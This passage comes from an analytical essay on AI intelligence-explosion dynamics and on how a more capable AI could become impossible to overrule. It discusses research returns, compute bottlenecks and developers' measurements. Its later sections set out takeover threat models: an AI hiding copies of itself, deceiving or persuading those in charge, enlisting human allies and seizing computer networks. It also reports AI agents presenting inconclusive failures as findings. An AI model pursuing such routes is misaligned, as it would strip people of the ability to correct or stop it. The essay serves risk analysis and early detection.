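| Efficiency only triples each year at the start | 25 months |
| λ is 1, with the same ratio of λ to β | 21 months |
| λ/β is 1.9, with the same β | 6 months |
| λ/β is 1.2, with the same β | 29 months |
| λ/β is 1 or less | Never |

λ is supposed to account for duplicated work, so 1.40 is a strange value for it. It means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress, whereas Ord treats 1 as the upper limit. This is why one row sets λ to 1. That correction delays the tenfold pace by only six months, but the value of 1.40 suggests that the estimates reflect something besides researchers' productivity.

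### Diminishing returns

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI software could be an exception. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) by Ho and Whitfill, who work with the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of papers published in a field, as a stand-in for research effort, with how fast the field's software had improved. Their central estimates of the returns to research effort range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models.

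The uncertainty is large. Given the model and data, the true value for language models has a 90% chance of being between about 1.1 and 3.2, a range entirely above 1. The corresponding ranges for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, which allow for either acceleration or a slowdown.

These ranges don't account for the possibility that the data measure the wrong thing. Papers about language models leave out ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, the design behind most language models uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software improvement, so they had to assume progress was steady. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some apparent software gains may have been possible only because of it. That would make the returns look too high. But most estimates ignore improvements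 made after a model's initial training, which would make the returns look too low.

Ho and Whitfill tried another method, using OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year (a tripling), computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending, so combined research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing software growth by effort growth gives returns of 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues, using similar data, settle on 1. The spending method therefore puts AI almost exactly on the boundary, while the method based on papers points towards acceleration.

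Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely. But it also measured effort by the number of human researchers, so its agreement with the estimates based on papers is only weak confirmation.

All these numbers also call for caution because economists developed the model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce by thousands or more within a few years. The model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. But researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have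 to come before others.

### Generation time

Another implausible consequence of the formula is that the inputs giving a tenfold pace after 15 months also give an infinite pace about seven weeks later. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains what such growth would require.

AI improves in rounds, although the equation models improvement as continuous. People or AIs have to design, build and deploy a better system before it can contribute to the next one. The time this takes is called the generation time. If it is always three months, only four rounds fit into a year, and their combined improvement is finite as long as each round's is, however large.

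To grow without limit by a particular date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before then. The rounds would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. If they take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, halving each time, all of them together take 24 months. If they take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that even small, diminishing improvements are enough if they add up without limit and the rounds shrink fast enough.

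Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would outpace any exponential but always remain finite. Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely than growth that reaches infinity, because the time between generations of AI probably has a minimum.

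Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. Progress first accelerates as AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, progress might continue at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and later level off as improvements run out. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth to flatten eventually into an S-shape, but nobody knows how capable AI would be by then.

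Whether growth becomes infinite matters little for keeping control of AI, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at today's pace into every year. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out that growth will become infinite, since it could speed up or slow down later. Measurements can still show whether AI progress is speeding up, which is more useful to know.

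Training is the main obstacle to short rounds of improvement. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this by improving an existing model instead of starting again, and Forethought points out that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so later runs could be shorter. Nobody knows how much time either method can save. If runs still took three months when progress was ten times as fast, each new model would be ahead of the last by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Long training runs could therefore slow an intelligence explosion while making the jump between models larger.

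### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most researchers might spend their time waiting for results. How much they could achieve would depend on how far thinking can replace experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response. A value above 1 means that cognitive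 labour and computing power can largely replace each other, while a value below 1 means that a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute.

Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. They then accounted for the growth of the largest models, which made an experiment near the full size of the latest model cost more each year. In this version, they counted how many such experiments a company could run. The elasticity came out at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

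The answer depends almost entirely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and the data cannot settle that. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could badly distort both results if the true ratio changed over the years.

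Those who expect an explosion reply that small experiments often predict the results of large ones, and that AI could improve these predictions. They also point out that with more efficient software, experiments need less compute. This second reply is weaker than it seems, because if experiments must grow along with the largest models, software that reduces the compute needed for both in the same proportion leaves the developer with as many large experiments per training run as before.

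AI research might speed up greatly even if computing power is a real bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula in which computing power holds research back only mildly (an elasticity of about 0.83). An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, and equal weight on researchers and computing power, the same formula gives a limit of only twofold. Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of 1. Adding AI researchers without adding chips would then cut the returns to research effort by two thirds, which lowers even their highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the feedback loop would die out.

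This seems the strongest objection to a rapid explosion driven by software alone. Developers could test it, for example by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover, as Ho and Whitfill suggest.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would become ten times as fast. Doubling the number of AI systems after that would not speed it up further, because the people's work would still take just as long. To go faster, AI would have to take over some of the remaining 10%.

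Having more AI researchers has a different effect from having better ones, but the simple model treats them alike. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra work on some tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage of work on others, so if AI researchers only become cheaper, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit research. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that automation could still produce an explosion if it spread quickly enough through both software and hardware research. But they know of no data on which tasks will remain hard or how much those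 tasks would slow research.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress to produce "growth spurts". If training a model has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and then stops falling. Some improvements also have a limit. If software runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. A real acceleration could therefore look like the start of an explosion but end once AI had used up the improvements it was good at finding.

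Progress might also accelerate only in narrow fields. AI learns quickly where a computer can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming, and much of AI research can be checked this way. In biology, feedback often requires slow and expensive experiments. An AI that became superhuman at making software efficient might therefore remain mediocre at much else, at least for a time. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

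### Whether AI can do open-ended research

Judging which questions are worth pursuing and when a result is good enough may resist automation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

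The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had also proposed lines of research much like the authors' own, but then tested them on small data sets, some of them artificial, and presented inconclusive failures as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Dozens of AI reviews told them that the papers weren't good enough, and they mostly responded by adding caveats. (Human researchers have been known to do this too.)

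Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's best model, but another attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, failed in nearly all the same ways. The study is good evidence that in mid-2026 AI could do the engineering of a research project much better than it could direct one. It is less clear how long this will remain true. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which AI and human researchers chose what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the people 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is easier than steering a project for six days, but it is part of the same skill.

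### What developers have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, so the best evidence comes from inside the companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. However, a person may still have decided what that code should do and checked that it worked. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only broad supervision is more informative, and it reached 26% in August 2026.

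Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggests that an increase in code might exaggerate the benefit, for example if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job or writes code that nobody would have bothered to write before (METR, 2026). Even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress by less than the gain itself, because progress also depends on computing power.

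AI speeds up overall progress less than it speeds up individual researchers, but estimates of how much less differ widely. Anthropic staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, but the company judged that its overall progress had sped up by much less than twofold. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, and METR guesses 3.5-fold. They don't all define productivity quite the same way, but the wide range shows how poorly anyone understands the link between faster researchers and faster progress.

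Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking how much each improvement in AI adds to research. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, as the staff survey suggests, each point raised it by about 9%. If productivity only doubled, which may be nearer the truth, each point raised it by about 4%.

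By this measure, AI progress had not become self-sustaining. However, the 9% is an average, and recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones. The threshold is also rough, because it assumes the returns to research effort are exactly 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which at least suggests the company finds the models' work worth paying for.

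Google DeepMind's evidence also suggests that an explosion in AI progress has not started. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

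Both statements could be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI might do a large part of that work while overall progress stays on its old trend. The developer would then depend on AI for its progress but still be far from an explosion. The situation may also have changed during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 doubted, for technical reasons, that growth would be explosive. Computing power was the obstacle they mentioned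 most often, in 11 interviews. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

The interviewed researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while the academics more often thought it would require new breakthroughs. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but their employers have to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies. Academics work in a culture that rewards scepticism, and one interviewee said that raising the subject there could make a person look like a crackpot. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field.

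Forecasts vary just as widely. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, AI experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple its pace by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of growth.

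Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. This length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months. Ord warns that even an infinite score on this measure would only mean that AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

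In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

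A major reason Patel changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly at problems whose solutions a computer can check, which include much of the engineering in AI research. It is weaker evidence about choosing a research question or abandoning a bad approach, where the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed. Patel's dates are reasonable if AI improves at those skills as quickly as it did at mathematics. Otherwise, AI could do a growing share of the work while the speed of research still depends on people.

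## From a more capable AI to one that cannot be overruled

Faster research would produce more capable AI, but not necessarily AI that people can't stop. A chess program can beat every human player, but its owner can still turn it off. The argument therefore needs a step from capability (what a system can do) to power (what it can make happen when others resist).

An AI's power depends on its capability, on what it can reach, such as machines, money and people who follow its instructions, and on how strong its opposition is. A simple program that can open a dam's floodgates has more power over the valley below than a highly capable AI that can only answer questions about dams. Most AI tests measure capability, so a rising score is weak evidence of power unless we also know what the AI has access to.

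### How much power would be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that an AI or a group of people has technology and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". It could then impose its aims even if everyone else resisted together. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. Technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*.

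It can be hard to tell whether anyone has such an advantage. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, readers argued about whether the United States had one in 1945. One suggested that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a great deal of territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. If people still disagree about this decades later, an AI considering an attempt could hardly be certain of success. A third reader suggested that an AI might try anyway, accepting even odds of supremacy or destruction that a government would probably refuse.

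The argument's second premise requires only that AI could resist people who try to overrule it, which is easier than taking over the world. Other states cannot easily tell a small state with nuclear weapons what to do, even though it cannot rule the world. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) points out that an AI that turns on its creators might not want to take over the world, but just to act more freely and hold off other, more powerful AIs. The paper also defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, which an AI could have and still lose the war it started.

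### Three ways to get there

The route that Bostrom's readers discuss most starts with one developer slightly ahead of its rivals. If its AI speeds up research before theirs does, a lead of a few months could matter as much as a lead of years does now. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace, roughly the difference between the AI of 2021 and the AI of 2026.

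AI might also gain power through numbers, without being much cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky writes that if AIs with human-like skills seek to disempower humanity and are about as numerous as people, or more so, "we've got a civilization-level problem". The top of the range that Chan and colleagues estimate for one developer is 200 million AI researchers, only a fortieth of the world's population. But copies of one model might all work for the same side, which the world's eight billion people have never done.

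The copies might not act together. Those working for different users would receive different instructions, and to plan anything together they would have to communicate through systems that people can monitor. They would also depend on data centres that someone else owns. Two hundred million copies would greatly help anyone designing a weapon or a fraud, but they would have no hands to do physical work.

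AI could gain control without winning a contest if people willingly gave it authority, as in gradual disempowerment. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes how this could happen for economic reasons. As AI makes up more of the economy, the incentives to develop it and to let it make decisions grow. For example, if one shipping company lets AI reroute its vessels immediately and a competitor waits for a manager to approve each change, the competitor loses business until it does the same. Both companies could in principle take the authority back, but the first to do so would lose money.

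Sotala stresses that such routes can combine. An AI that had gradually gained a lot of power might then find a way to gain far more, and it would start from a much better position than a program in a laboratory.

### Whether one project could outrun the rest

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could pull far ahead. He thinks "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made tools. To become better at everything, a project would have to improve thousands of these tools faster than the rest of the world does. It could keep its inventions secret, but it would then lose the income from selling them. Hanson compares believers in a sudden takeover to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and involves iron and coal, and who might imagine a blacksmith building an industry alone and using it to subdue the town.

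Hanson expects growth to speed up sharply, but across the economy as a whole, with no single project leaving the others behind. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he predicts that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

The argument about separate tools is much weaker now that training a single language model improves its performance on many tasks at once. The argument about rivals has weakened less, because several companies train models of similar ability and a discovery at one usually spreads to others soon.

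Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion without relying on Hanson's account of intelligence. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period, growing by about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Christiano's reasoning, as quoted in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, is that "we will probably have a slightly worse AI" before an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already have transformed economies and armies, so the strongest AI would face opponents that were nearly as well equipped, rather than today's world.

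In Grace's discussion, Christiano also estimated how much a small project would have to grow. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive would be like a trillion-dollar enterprise, still smaller than the world's armed forces. At ten thousand times, it would account for a modest share of world output. Christiano thought a firm that became so dominant was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in stealing everyone else's.

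Christiano conceded that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if they surprised most of the world. He also conceded that a resource could suddenly become far more valuable. If the ability to do AI research turned out to matter most, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%. He considered this unlikely but worth thinking about. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

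Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that smooth progress in technology does not guarantee smooth effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but being close had little practical use. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, even though reaching that point may take only slightly more capability. Yudkowsky also points to chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. These examples show that Christiano's conclusion does not follow automatically from the existence of a slightly worse AI. They do not show that a sudden jump in power is likely, and Yudkowsky offers his own scenario only as one that nobody has ruled out.

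### What a lead is worth when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, granted Christiano's picture of the future, a rerun of the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much as those 30 years. Technology projects often have leads of that length. A project could keep its lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's public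 discoveries while keeping its own secret. Leaks might not eliminate the lead, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

About a year later Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 ideas its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 a year, they are three years behind. If everyone becomes ten times as fast, the rivals can find the same 300 ideas in less than four months. Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has.

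This does not happen if the leader makes all its own progress. Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

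The answer therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress is private. In an intelligence explosion, a developer's own AI would do most of the research, and the developer would have no need to publish it. This resembles the two cars much more than the wind, so Kokotajlo's original conclusion is more plausible for an explosion inside one company than for the widely shared progress he was discussing. He still thought that one company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably end up with a decisive advantage. This is a guess, and such guesses easily go wrong. The original post equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years.

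The naval comparison has another weakness. A nation 30 years ahead in 1860 would have had the new ships, the shipyards to build more and the sailors to man them, while a company 30 years ahead in software would have only the plans for such things. Christiano drew much the same distinction. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a corporation could. Kokotajlo answered that the corporation would not have to fight the United States, because it could take over the government through lobbying and activism, helped by better technology and "maybe some skullduggery". He added that the corporation's own AIs might already have taken it over. By this point the two disagreed mainly about how easily a small group can take control of a much larger one, and hardly at all about how fast AI would advance.

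### AI as normal technology

Another objection would apply even if one developer were far ahead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a rival species. They intend "normal" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, considers the fundamental question in arguments about AI to be whether they are right.

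Their case rests on the stages a technology goes through before it changes much. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan starts with a new method, such as the language model. Products based on it come next, such as an editor that helps programmers write code, followed by early users and then the slow adaptation of everyone else. Each stage has its own pace, and Narayanan sees a big gap between a good model and a useful product. Where mistakes are dangerous, he and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

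This argument is strong when applied to control. Suppose a model passed every medical examination tomorrow. Before it could prescribe drugs, legislators would have to change the law, insurers would have to agree to cover its mistakes, and hospitals would have to rebuild their records and retrain their staff. Any of these people could refuse without being cleverer than the model. People could likewise refuse to let an AI run a bank, a port or an army. An AI could become twice as capable without gaining any authority, because power in a modern society comes largely from institutions and physical resources that it does not own.

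After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor gained new admirers for their earlier essay, but did not welcome this kind of support. They restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that if an update to one product can change what someone believes about the future of AI, that person cannot have had much evidence. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model does not refute their view. This is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test by watching AI improve. A better test would be how quickly organisations let AI take important decisions without a person's approval.

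One reply, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. A more serious problem is that slow adoption protects only places where someone has to adopt the AI. An AI company can use AI for its own research without the consent of hospitals or regulators, and frontier developers already do so on a large scale. The stages also describe how people grant authority to AI, so they don't cover an AI that seizes control of a computer system without permission.

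Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Yudkowsky expects slow institutions to delay AI's effects. In the exchange with Christiano, he observes that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. He concludes that better AI will change little until there is "an AI over the threshold to bypass bureaucracy". Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect time to adapt, while Yudkowsky expects the world to look normal until shortly before it ends. Which of them is right depends on how much an AI could take without permission, which differs between computers and factories.

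### Networks and factories

Capability translates most directly into power inside a computer network, where commands take effect in a fraction of a second, copying a program costs almost nothing, and an intruder doesn't need official permission to act. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's December test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network every time, typically in about 15 hours, although nobody was defending it.

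An AI that controlled real networks could read private messages, move money, impersonate managers and find more computers to run on. It could easily act faster than a committee could meet. But keeping control of a network is harder than getting in. The owners can unplug the machines, and they can bring in their own AI, which Christiano would expect them to have.

Physical power takes longer to gain, because thinking is only part of the work. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design and three years to manufacture in quantity, including building the factory. If AI cut the design time to a week, the total would fall from five years to about three. A software-only attack that would otherwise take two years to design would be ready in a week.

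Most of the Manhattan Project's money paid for the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and comparatively little for designing the atomic bomb. This is probably part of why the Soviet Union needed four years to copy the bomb, since spies could supply designs but the country still had to build its own reactors. Christiano likewise thought AI was better suited to productive work than to war, which requires heavy investment in personnel and equipment.

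AI could shorten construction as well as design, by planning the work better and eventually by supplying robots to do it. But the first robots would depend on people to run the factories, mine the metals and generate the electricity. No one knows how long it would take to get from there to an industry that needs no people. The time could fall a great deal as robots improve, but it would probably still be much longer than 15 hours.

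Yudkowsky thinks an AI could avoid most of the delays of ordinary industry by designing molecular machinery that builds what it needs. He expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In that scenario, a good enough design would give the AI physical power almost immediately. The fastest takeover scenarios depend on such machinery, which nobody has built, while the slower ones depend on existing factories and people.

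### Which routes need physical power

An AI might get out of control without any physical power of its own, but it would need much more to stay out of control once people were determined to stop it. The table shows what each step requires.

| What the AI does | What it needs in the physical world |
|---|---|
| Hides copies of itself | Computers and electricity that others pay for |
| Deceives or persuades those in charge | Nothing further |
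| Keeps authority that people gave it | People who go on carrying out its decisions |
| Survives a united effort to cut it off | Its own electricity, repairs and defences |
| Conquers a world that resists | Weapons, and factories to replace them |

In the first three rows, people do the physical work, often without realising whom they are helping. The Spanish conquest of the Americas is an extreme example. One reader in Grace's discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each defeated an empire with a few hundred men, as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Others objected that European diseases had done much of the killing and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo thought the rebels strengthened the comparison, because an AI would have human allies too. Its rise to power might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advises one side on strategy, and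 "when the dust settles, somehow the AI is in charge".

An AI that used a human army in this way would not have to wait for robots. But soldiers can desert and technicians can stop work, so its power would last only as long as enough people were deceived, divided or afraid. An AI might escape its developer's control years before it could manage without human labour. During that time people could still defeat it if they knew what was happening and agreed to act.

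## Whether anyone would notice in time

To stop an AI while it still depends on human labour, people might need to notice that AI progress is accelerating, that a particular system is misaligned, and that they are losing control of it.

Different people see the signs of acceleration, misalignment and loss of control. Acceleration shows first in developers' test results, often for models that nobody outside the company has seen. Misalignment shows in a model's behavior and in the reasoning that many models write out as they work, which developers can read if they choose to. A loss of control may be most obvious to an outsider, such as a company whose servers an AI has broken into.

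### Signs of acceleration

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on AI that does AI research, with participants from frontier developers, government and universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the workshop's conclusions, including that new data may not settle the disagreement over how fast AI will improve, so it "may be difficult to either detect or rule out" an intelligence explosion in advance.

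Noticing in time is difficult partly because people who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away unwelcome evidence. If a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect slow progress see a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame clumsy software that developers will soon improve. If AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress think the remaining tasks will follow. Those who expect slow progress reply that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so the rest will be harder.

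AI would do a growing share of the research at first whether progress later exploded, ran out of improvements or was held up by work that only people can do. An increase in that share therefore would not show which of these outcomes was coming.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI progresses through a series of research skills: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting direction. In January 2026 they knew of no standard tests for the last two. The six-day projects that Kirgis and colleagues graded were an early attempt to test them. AI may do well at these two only shortly before full automation, but how long it takes to learn the earlier ones could give some warning. For example, if AI took four years to learn engineering but only one to learn to run experiments, it might soon learn to have ideas too.

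The table shows some of the other indicators they propose.

| Indicator | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the tasks AI can complete | Whether AI could run long projects | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Pace of improvement in training methods | Whether automation is speeding up progress | Companies hold the data |
| Size of the tasks that researchers hand to AI | How far AI works alone | Hard to compare between companies |
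| Hiring of engineers and scientists | Which work companies expect AI to do | AI may sideline staff before hiring changes |
| Gap between the best internal and public models | How much outsiders cannot see | Companies must disclose it |

Toner and colleagues consider the first two, along with researchers' own impressions, especially valuable and feasible to collect now. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, would also track how researchers divide their time and how often AI subverts the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a dashboard that combines such figures with tests of dangerous abilities and data on where organisations use AI agents for safety-critical work. These proposals would make an acceleration easier to see once it had begun, but they could not show how far it would go.

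### How long it took to see a doubling

Measurements from 2026 give some idea of the delay in noticing. That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded from public data that an acceleration might be starting but that it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos Preview was striking, but it was a single data point that an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of four public measures, apparently because developers had begun to train models that reason at length before answering. It could not give a precise rate because several different curves fitted the data well.

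METR learned more because Anthropic let it see internal data and interview staff for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Earlier in the year, Anthropic had judged that its overall progress had sped up by much less than twofold. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this figure very uncertain.

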